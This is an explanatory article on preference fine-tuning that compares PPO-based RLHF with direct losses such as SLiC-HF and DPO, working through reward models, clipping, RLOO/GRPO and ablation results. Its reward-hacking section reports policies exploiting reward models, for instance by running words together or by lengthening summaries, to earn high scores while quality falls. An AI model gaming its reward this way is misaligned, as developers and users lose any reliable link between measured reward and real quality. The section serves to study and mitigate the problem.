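# Preference fine-tuning without reinforcement learning: likelihood calibration and direct preference losses compared with PPO-based RLHF

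## What preference fine-tuning is, and the two ways to do it

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training in which a large language model learns from people's choices between alternative responses. A developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with unrelated facts about governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model of the same size that had gone through the later training stages answered in two sentences and stopped. That change comes partly from imitating good answers and partly from training on preferences.

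There are two ways to do preference fine-tuning. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model to score responses and then adjusts the language model until its responses score well, traditionally using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The newer one doesn't use reinforcement learning. It computes a loss, the quantity that training reduces, directly from the probabilities the language model gives to the better and the worse response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents RLHF and the best-known direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO), as mathematically connected ways to use the same labels. This connection makes them worth comparing, since both can start from the same model and data and aim at nearly the same thing.

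### Why imitation is not enough

Training a model to imitate example responses is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to give each token of those responses a high probability. Both kinds of preference training normally start from a model that has been through SFT.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a mismatch between the SFT loss and the quality of the text. The loss penalizes both an invented fact and a harmless synonym as departures from the reference text, without accounting for how serious each error is. It also rewards the model for matching every human text in the dataset, including the poor ones. This limits the quality of a model trained on summaries scraped from the web, since a perfect imitator of mediocre summaries writes mediocre summaries. *Direct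 Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point using the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer may want the model to know of the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers about the subject.

Imitating only the responses that people preferred discards the information in the rejected ones. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with a direct loss on summaries of Reddit posts. It measured the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. Here the judge was a model trained on human choices, and the opponent was the human-written summary. Further imitation of the preferred summaries raised the win rate from 45% to 52%, while a direct loss that also used the rejected summaries from the same human comparisons reached 83%.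 Some of that gap may be due to length, because the summaries also grew from 31 to 41 words on average, but ten extra words are unlikely to account for all of it.

Comparisons are also easier to collect than ideal answers. Writing an excellent reply takes skill and time, while choosing between two replies only requires reading them and picking one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect human feedback to have its largest advantage where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

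Preference labels are easy to collect but not necessarily reliable. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, researchers who compared the same pairs agreed 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues measured about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers, where random choice would give 50%. Any method that learns from such labels has to treat them as noisy evidence.

### Pairs, policies and likelihoods

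Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, the one a judge preferred (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response). The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for picking actions. For a language model, an action is a whole response, and the policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

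The probability of one whole response is its sequence likelihood. A language model produces text token by token, each with a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the sequence likelihood is the product of these. Take a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Its likelihood is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Products of this kind shrink fast. Forty tokens at 0.5 each come to less than one in a trillion. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

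−0.693 − 1.609 − 0.223 = −2.525,

which is the natural logarithm of 0.08, up to rounding. Since every further token adds another number that is zero or below, longer responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods whatever their quality. That is a nuisance for any loss that compares two responses of different lengths.

Preference training also needs a fixed point. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model, and the developer wants the policy to improve on it without wandering too far away. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a given response, take the policy's log-likelihood and subtract the reference model's; the KL divergence is the average of this difference over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If only two responses A and B were possible, and the reference model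 gave each a probability of 0.5, a policy with 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B would have a KL divergence of

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A policy with 0.99 and 0.01 would be at about 0.64.

Finally, it matters which model wrote the responses in a pair. Responses sampled from the policy are on-policy, while those from another model or an earlier version of the policy are off-policy. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training uses responses that the model generates during training. A public dataset is off-policy for nearly everyone who downloads it. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained Google's T5 models on choices between summaries that came from other models. PPO samples from the current policy throughout training, although its reward model may well have learned from older pairs.

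### From choices to scores

To learn from noisy choices one needs a rule that links the quality of two responses to the chance that a judge picks one of them. Nearly all the work on RLHF and DPO uses the rule that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. Lambert shows how this becomes the form in common use. Write each strength as e to the power of a score r, which can be any number, and the share turns into

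P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one response has a score of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the model expects 82 judges out of 100 to pick the first response. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same answer. Only the gap counts, a fact that becomes important in the derivation of DPO.

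A reward model supplies these scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all the pairs. In the example above the loss is 0.20 if the judge chose the response with the higher score and 1.70 if the judge chose the other. Confident mistakes therefore cost far more than confident successes save, and most of the pressure on the reward model comes from pairs that it ranks wrongly or cannot separate.

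The Bradley–Terry rule is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, that it makes preferences depend only on score differences and rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A. Real judges do produce cycles, for example when accuracy decides one comparison and tone another. They also disagree with one another, and a single score per response averages over their differences. The rule is still a reasonably good approximation. Bai and colleagues checked how often people had picked the higher-scoring response at different score gaps. With a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the observed rates followed the sigmoid curve closely; with one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, the predictions were slightly under-confident. The check covers responses like those in the training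 data, so it is little evidence about kinds of responses the reward model has never seen.

### One objective, two routes

That limit explains the shape of the goal that preference fine-tuning pursues. The aim is a policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − beta × KL divergence from the reference model.

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompts in the data. The developer sets beta, a positive number that controls how strongly the policy is pulled towards the reference model. To see beta's effect in the two-response example, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.

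| Probabilities of A and B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, beta = 1 | Objective, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

The moderate policy is the best of the three when beta is 1, but the near-certain policy is best when beta is 0.1, because the penalty then has little effect.

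Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to what the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a text, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the original model.

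To optimize this objective, RLHF fits the reward model, samples responses from the policy, scores them and updates the policy. It uses reinforcement learning because sampling text is a series of discrete choices, and one cannot simply differentiate through them. DPO starts from the same objective and rearranges it so that the policy's likelihoods, measured against the reference model's, replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), the other direct method of 2023, is less closely tied to this objective. Its loss penalizes the policy unless the log-likelihood of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and an imitation term, instead of a KL penalty, keeps the policy near its starting point.

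### The early evidence and where it came from

Most early comparisons between the two routes rest on two datasets of human preferences. The first is Reddit TL;DR, named after the abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put before a summary of their own post. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI filtered about three million posts down to 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality. About 117,000 of these posts are for training. The group added 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They chose Reddit over the more common news datasets because copying the opening of a news article already makes a strong summary, but copying from a Reddit post does not.

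The Helpful and Harmless dialogues come from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model, mostly one of 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible replies at each turn. Workers seeking help picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers asked to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful reply, so training treats the other one as better. The paper lists 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, about 162,000 in all, though later work, including that of Rafailov and colleagues, usually gives the total as 170,000. The dataset has no example answers to imitate, and no standard SFT model came with it. Rafailov and colleagues had to make a starting model by training it to imitate the chosen replies, which is one reason dialogue results are harder to compare across papers than TL;DR results.

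In 2017, researchers trained agents to play Atari games using human choices between clips of behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 in 2019, using a reward model, PPO and the KL penalty. Five thousand comparisons were enough to shift the style of a text, but training on 60,000 summarisation comparisons produced what the group called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and supervised their labellers much more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to all kinds of instructions. Labellers preferred the output of its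 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI then used nearly the same method for ChatGPT. By 2023, RLHF with PPO was standard, but people often complained that it was expensive. SLiC-HF and DPO were both introduced that year to provide the same benefit without reinforcement learning.

Their case rests on simplicity, tuning, compute and quality. A simpler method needs fewer models and stages, and less can go wrong in the code that joins them. Tuning means finding settings at which training succeeds at all, which Zhao and colleagues say takes "niche expertise" with PPO. Compute covers memory and processor time, and PPO has to keep additional networks loaded and generate text during training. Quality is how often people, or a trustworthy substitute, prefer the resulting responses. If quality falls far behind, gains in the other three are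 worth little to a developer.

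## Training with a reward model and PPO, step by step

RLHF starts by fitting the reward model to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Before optimising against it, developers test it on held-out pairs and count how often it scores the chosen response higher. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's TL;DR summarisation pipeline as open code, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their reward models were right on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the held-out pairs.

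Noisy labels limit how high those figures can go. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on only 72% of the training pairs. The held-out pairs also cover more combinations of summary-writing models than the training pairs do, 241 against 47. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons added only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the reward model about 1.8.

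A reward model can be accurate on average and still have a systematic bias. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But when a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while human judges preferred it in 76.4%. A policy trained against this model can therefore gain reward by writing longer summaries.

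### The four networks and the training loop

PPO then keeps four networks in play, and trains two of them.

| Network | Usual starting point | What it does | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Value network | Reward model | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes |
| Reward model | SFT model, then trained on pairs | Scores each finished response | No |
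| Reference model | SFT model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |

The policy and the value network could share most of their parameters, which would save memory. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because updates to a shared network can damage the pretrained policy early in training.

Each round begins with the current policy writing responses to a batch of prompts. This step needs no human labels or example answers. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 and sampled a million responses in a full run, going through the training posts more than eight times.

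The reward model reads each finished response and returns one score. The training program then compares the policy with the reference model at every token and works out

reward at token t = −beta × (log policy probability − log reference probability),

adding the reward model's score at the last token only. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives 0.25. The difference in logarithms is 0.693, and with the beta of 0.05 that both groups used, the token costs about 0.035. A summary of 40 tokens with an average difference of 0.2 loses 0.4 in total, so a score of 2.0 becomes 1.6. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model does earns a small bonus. It is only on average, over the policy's own samples, that the term is a penalty.

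One score for 40 tokens leaves open which of them deserve the credit. PPO treats each token as a separate action and uses the value network to divide the credit up. Before each token, the value network predicts how much reward the rest of the response will bring. The program measures how far each step changed that outlook:

surprise(t) = reward(t) + value(t + 1) − value(t).

The advantage of a token is its own surprise plus a fading share of the later ones:

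advantage(t) = surprise(t) + lambda × surprise(t + 1) + lambda² × surprise(t + 2) + …

If the value network predicts 1.0 before the second-to-last token of a response and 1.6 before the last, and the final score is 2.0, the surprises are 0.6 and 0.4, ignoring the KL penalty. With lambda at its usual setting of 0.95, the earlier token has an advantage of 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.98. A lambda of 0 would give 0.6, an estimate that depends heavily on the value network's predictions. A lambda of 1 would give 1.0, the final score minus the first prediction. This avoids bias from the value network's errors but varies more from sample to sample.

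### The clipped update

The program now has to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. The simplest way is to take a single step along the gradient. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes two practical problems with this: each batch of responses can be used for only one update, and one large step based on a noisy estimate can ruin the model.

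PPO deals with both by limiting how much any token can contribute. The program stores the probability each token had when the policy sampled it. During the update it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to the stored one, and maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − epsilon, 1 + epsilon) × advantage).

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this objective and reported its best results with an epsilon of 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

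If a token has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability has already risen by 30% in this round, its ratio is 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, and the objective takes the smaller, 0.60. This value stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the gradient for this token is zero and no longer raises its probability. If the advantage is −0.5 with the same ratio, the terms are −0.65 and −0.60. The smaller is now the unclipped −0.65, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient can lower the probability of a token that became more likely although it made the response worse.

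This limit lets the program safely reuse the same batch several times; Huang and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both made four passes. The program also trains the value network to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Then the policy generates a new batch and the next round begins. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within a round, since the stored probabilities date from the start of that round, while the KL penalty limits its drift from the fixed reference model over the whole run.

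Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, but −0.39 without any clipping or penalty, which is worse than acting at random. Those policies were small networks trained from scratch. Training is much less sensitive to these choices when it starts from a pretrained language model.

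### Details that decide whether it works

Reproducing OpenAI's results from the steps above proved hard. Huang and colleagues list more than twenty details of data handling and code, several of which concern the special token that marks the end of a response. Programs also use a padding token to fill short responses up to a common length, and often the same token serves both purposes. Because the loss in supervised training ignores padding, it then ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens.

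The reward model's output is also meaningful only at the end marker, because its training loss applied only there. In one sample summary, the outputs at the other tokens shown were nearly all negative, some below −7, while the output at the end marker was 0.65. Code that reads the score one position too early optimises noise. A response with no end marker has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave every such response a fixed −1, which also discourages rambling. They had already shifted the reward model's scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0. Without some such anchor, −1 could be a mild penalty or even a reward, because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores.

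Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be turned off. Otherwise, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. This makes the KL penalty unreliable and causes the ratio in the clipped objective to differ from 1 before the policy has changed.

Initializing the value network from the reward model matters for a similar reason. The first policy updates depend on advantage estimates computed from the value network's predictions, so if those predictions start out random, the updates move the policy in random directions.

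The last detail is whitening, or rescaling a batch of numbers to a standard spread. Huang and colleagues whiten the advantages so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also counts advantage whitening among the factors that matter most for PPO. Huang and colleagues also tested whitening the rewards themselves, which is optional. This made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but at equal lengths the two versions did about equally well. For most of the other details, they give a reason but don't test the system without the detail, so the list is better evidence of what a working system contains than of how much each part contributes.

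### Reward hacking

Even a correctly implemented pipeline can fail, because the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score, which can differ from the judges' preferences. Where they differ, training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. This is called reward hacking, or over-optimisation, and it shows up as a reward that keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

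Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs reached higher rewards than the healthy runs, even after subtracting the KL penalty. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, because both policies had started running words together without spaces. The reward model's low agreement with GPT-3.5 had been a warning sign. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with it on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% for the largest.

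Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with human judges. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. The summaries first improved, then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Human labels are too expensive for measuring this curve closely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model. A reward model of 6 billion parameters played the part of the true judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs, from which smaller "proxy" reward models learned, and PPO trained policies against the proxies. The true score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

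true score = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). For an illustration, let a be 1. If b is 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20; if b is 0.3, it comes at about 106. Gao and colleagues could keep a the same for reward models of every size, so a larger reward model helps by lowering b, and a modest change in b buys a lot of room. More comparisons helped too, although below about 2,000 the reward models barely beat guessing. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than small ones.

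The KL penalty is the standard defence, but Gao and colleagues found that at any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without it. The penalty only made the run settle sooner, much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Still, Huang and colleagues' failed runs used the usual penalty and ended at KL divergences of around 50 and 85.

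Information from outside the reward model helps more. A developer can have people or a separate model judge samples during training and keep the version from before quality declined. The developer can also update the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues designed their pipeline to allow collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's summaries and training again. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from DeepSeek, describes retraining the reward model on the current policy's output mixed with 10% older data. Developers can correct a known bias directly. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, subtracts a penalty proportional to length.

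How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain that grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, letting the policy drift further brings risk and no benefit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the logarithm from 9.2 to 11.5, which raises the limit by only about 12%. The paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge, fit the limit closely, but they used simpler optimisation methods than PPO. The problem is not specific to reinforcement learning, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve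 for direct losses.

### Dropping the value network

The value network is usually as large as the policy, and its predictions are hard to get right because it must predict the outcome at every token, while a real score comes only at the end. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Back to Basics* whether preference training needs a value network at all. In their PPO runs, the best lambda was 1, the setting that relies least on the value network's predictions. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. They argue this is because a pretrained and fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the extreme updates that PPO guards against are rare.

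They therefore went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated the whole response as one action. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of a response's log-likelihood by the response's reward minus a baseline, which is a typical reward used for comparison. In their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Lambert explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

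*DeepSeekMath* introduced a close relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* takes the average of the whole group as the baseline and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and moves the KL penalty out of the reward into a separate term of the loss. Four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 would get these advantages:

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
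|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +4.00 | +1.60 |

Within one prompt, the two columns differ only in scale, but the scale factor varies across prompts. Dividing the rewards by 100, to 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, would leave the GRPO advantages unchanged but make RLOO's a hundred times smaller. With a noisy reward model, GRPO can therefore make large policy updates based on reward differences that mean very little.

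Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO, using four responses per prompt, with PPO on three combinations of data and model, with GPT-4 as the judge. On TL;DR summaries, RLOO's win rate was 77.9% and PPO's was 67.6%. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, RLOO won 43.7% to PPO's 29.2% with a Pythia model, and 64.1% to 32.0% with a Llama model. The Llama gap may be misleading, because PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's 60.6, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. They also used no human judges and did not study over-optimisation. Their results are good evidence that the value network is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that RLOO is better than well-tuned PPO. RLOO also spends longer on generation because it needs several responses per prompt.

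### PPO in 2025 and 2026

Developers also use the simpler algorithms outside mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO in general post-training and credits it with aligning the model more closely with human preferences. Lambert notes that the distinctions between these algorithms are small, since one can combine RLOO's advantage estimates with PPO's clipping. He also observes that KL penalties have become less common as developers have turned to reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where many omit them. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program can verify the answer than when a reward model estimates human preferences.

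Research on preference training still uses PPO. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses standard PPO as the baseline in its experiments on reducing toxic output, and *PS-PPO* (2026) proposes a version without a value network to reduce computation and peak memory. The broader approach of reinforcement learning against a reward model has lasted better than PPO in particular. *Rufus-Air* chose this approach over DPO for its preference stage so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses. It used an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters and took only the prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data, not the human choices. Companies with closed models seldom publish which algorithm they use, so outsiders cannot tell how much preference training still relies on full PPO.

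## Calibrating sequence likelihoods: SLiC and SLiC-HF

A language model trained by imitation gives sensible text a higher likelihood than nonsense, but its likelihoods don't reliably show which of two sensible texts is better. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this by having BART, a pretrained model, write several summaries of each news article in a set. They picked out the best and worst summaries of each article by ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.80% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

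The cause is the SFT loss, which never compares two non-reference responses, even though the model has to choose between such responses when it generates text.

The weakness shows when a program searches for a likely response. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the finished text with the highest likelihood, usually after correcting for length. Widening BART's search from 4 parallel texts to 100 lowered its score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, from 44.29 to 42.79. Chat models have the same problem. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, on human preference pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. Even with each log-likelihood divided by the length of the response, both models scored the human-preferred response higher in only 45% of pairs.

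### Ranking by similarity to a reference

BRIO's remedy is to train the model on its own candidates. The program generates several summaries per article, sorts them by ROUGE, and for every pair in the sorted list adds this to the loss:

max(0, score(worse) − score(better) + rank gap × margin).

The score is a summary's log-likelihood divided by a power of its length. The rank gap is the difference between two summaries' positions in the list. An ordinary imitation loss on the reference preserves the model's ability to write summaries. The best results came from weighting the ranking loss 100 times as heavily as the imitation loss, which raised ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 47.78. With the ranking loss alone, the model could still pick good summaries from a list but could no longer write them.

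The retrained model ordered the best and worst summaries correctly 79.63% of the time, and a wider beam now helped slightly. About 3% of the reference summaries contain "click here", a leftover from web pages. BART learned the phrase and used it in 96 of its test summaries, but BRIO's model never used it, probably because candidates containing it seldom scored well.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, turned the idea into a general third stage after pretraining and SFT, which they named sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They also ranked a model's outputs by similarity to the reference, but measured it by comparing the model's own internal representations of the two texts, matching spans of one, two, four and eight tokens. This adds little computation and avoids training on the metric later used to evaluate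 the model. It improved on the fine-tuned model by an average of 3.20%, about the same as ranking by ROUGE (3.26%).

They also compared four losses. The simplest trains the model to separate the log-likelihoods of a random pair of candidates by a fixed margin, and it gained 4.27%. The others, which used a whole list of candidates or the size of the difference in similarity, gained between 3.47% and 3.63%. The order of the candidates therefore seems to provide most of the useful information, although differences of under one percentage point on four datasets are weak evidence. Calibration had a clearer benefit in beam search, where removing the length correction reduced the quality of fine-tuned models by about 5% but barely affected calibrated ones.

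Both methods treat the human-written reference as the ideal, so they share SFT's weakness on data such as Reddit posts, where many references are mediocre.

### The SLiC-HF loss

SLiC-HF keeps the fixed-margin loss and replaces similarity with human preference. For each preference pair the loss is

loss = max(0, delta − log P(chosen) + log P(rejected)) − lambda × log P(target).

The first term is the calibration loss. It is zero when the chosen response's log-likelihood exceeds the rejected one's by at least delta, and it grows in a straight line as the gap falls short. Take a delta of 1, the value that Zhao and colleagues used, and a pair with log-likelihoods of −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one. The policy is then about seven times as likely to write the rejected response, and the calibration loss is

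max(0, 1 + 40 − 38) = 3.

Training can lower this by raising the first log-likelihood, lowering the second, or both. If an update moves them to −39 and −43, the loss becomes

max(0, 1 + 39 − 43) = max(0, −3) = 0.

The chosen response is now about 55 times as likely as the rejected one. A margin of 1 requires only a factor of 2.7, so the pair no longer contributes to the gradient. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the same result for a pair's influence on the trained model, which is exactly zero once the pair has passed its margin. For pairs that fall short, the loss has the same slope whether the shortfall is 0.1 or 10. Training therefore acts on the pairs that the policy orders wrongly or only just correctly, and gives no extra weight to the worst mistakes, some of which may be labelling errors.

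The calibration loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-likelihoods. Values of −60 and −64 give the same loss as −39 and −43, even though the policy is far less likely to write either response in the first case. The second term counteracts this drop in likelihood. It is the ordinary imitation loss on a target response, weighted by lambda, and it stays active after the calibration loss has reached zero. The target can be the human-written reference from the SFT data or the best of the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues compare this term to the KL penalty in RLHF and point out that it needs no extra copy of the SFT model. However, it constrains the policy less, because it supports the likelihood of the target responses, while the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes.

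It is unclear how much the imitation term matters. BRIO's model could not generate text without it, but in Zhao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, about 85% of the gain remained after they removed it. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), from largely the same Google team, varied lambda from 0 to 500. The win rate, according to a judge not used in training, stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%, so the team dropped the term. But they trained on samples from the SFT model itself, so their test is weak evidence about pairs generated by other models.

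### Two sources of pairs

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the preference pairs. The direct version trains on the human TL;DR comparisons as they are, so it needs no second model or sampling and is nearly as easy to run as SFT.

Sample-and-rank builds new pairs from the model's own output:

1. Train a ranking model on the human pairs. It reads a post and two summaries, A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one.
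2. Sample 8 summaries from the SFT model for each post in the SFT training data.
3. Hold a knockout tournament. The ranking model compares the 8 summaries in four pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two summaries.
4. Train the policy with the SLiC-HF loss on the seven resulting pairs, with the winner of each as the chosen response.

The overall winner appears in three of the seven pairs, while half of the summaries lose in the first round and appear only once. Liu and colleagues observe that this skews the data towards high-scoring samples.

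All sampling and ranking takes place before training starts, so the training loop doesn't generate any text. But sample-and-rank still needs a learned model to rank the samples, which developers fit to human preference pairs just as they fit the reward model in RLHF. The ranking model was also large, with 11 billion parameters to the policy's 770 million, because smaller ones didn't train reliably. The method avoids reinforcement learning but not reward modelling, and ranking errors can still train the policy toward worse outputs.

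A reward model can replace the ranking model. On held-out human preference pairs, the ranking model was right 73.23% of the time and a reward model of the same size 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that converting people's choices between two summaries into separate scores introduces noise. However, they trained their reward model to label single summaries as "Good" or "Bad" instead of training it on score differences with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the comparison may not hold for standard reward models.

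### What the ablations found

The main results come from the 770-million-parameter policy. The ranking model evaluated each system's summaries by comparing them with the human-written references, which average 27 words.

| Training | Win rate against references | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| Further SFT on the best of 8 samples | 65.43% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.92% | 41.0 |
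| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the reward model | 82.42% | 38.4 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the ranking model | 86.21% | 38.0 |

Sample-and-rank and further SFT on the best samples both drew 8 summaries per post and ordered them with the same ranking model. Further SFT on the tournament winners alone gained about 20 percentage points, and sample-and-rank, which trained on pairs from the tournament, gained about 41. Roughly half of sample-and-rank's improvement therefore depends on contrasting better samples with worse ones.

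Using the best sample instead of the reference as the imitation target made little difference, with a win rate of 85.51%, so the method can work on prompts that have no human-written answer. Drawing 64 samples per post instead of 8 raised the win rate only to 86.41%. Increasing the policy to 11 billion parameters helped much more, with the SFT model reaching 62.34% and sample-and-rank 96.10%.

The win rates don't show that the direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training and never stabilized in length, even though its calibration loss fell as expected. Sample-and-rank did converge. The direct version's 82.92% win rate comes from a checkpoint that Zhao and colleagues selected with the ranking model, so in this experiment the direct version needed a ranking model to decide when to stop, although it doesn't need one for the training itself.

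Zhao and colleagues suspect that the drift arises because other models wrote the summaries in the human pairs, and these can differ a lot from what the policy would write. Using raw log-likelihoods may add to the drift, because they put a longer chosen summary at a disadvantage and the policy can compensate by favouring long summaries in general. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

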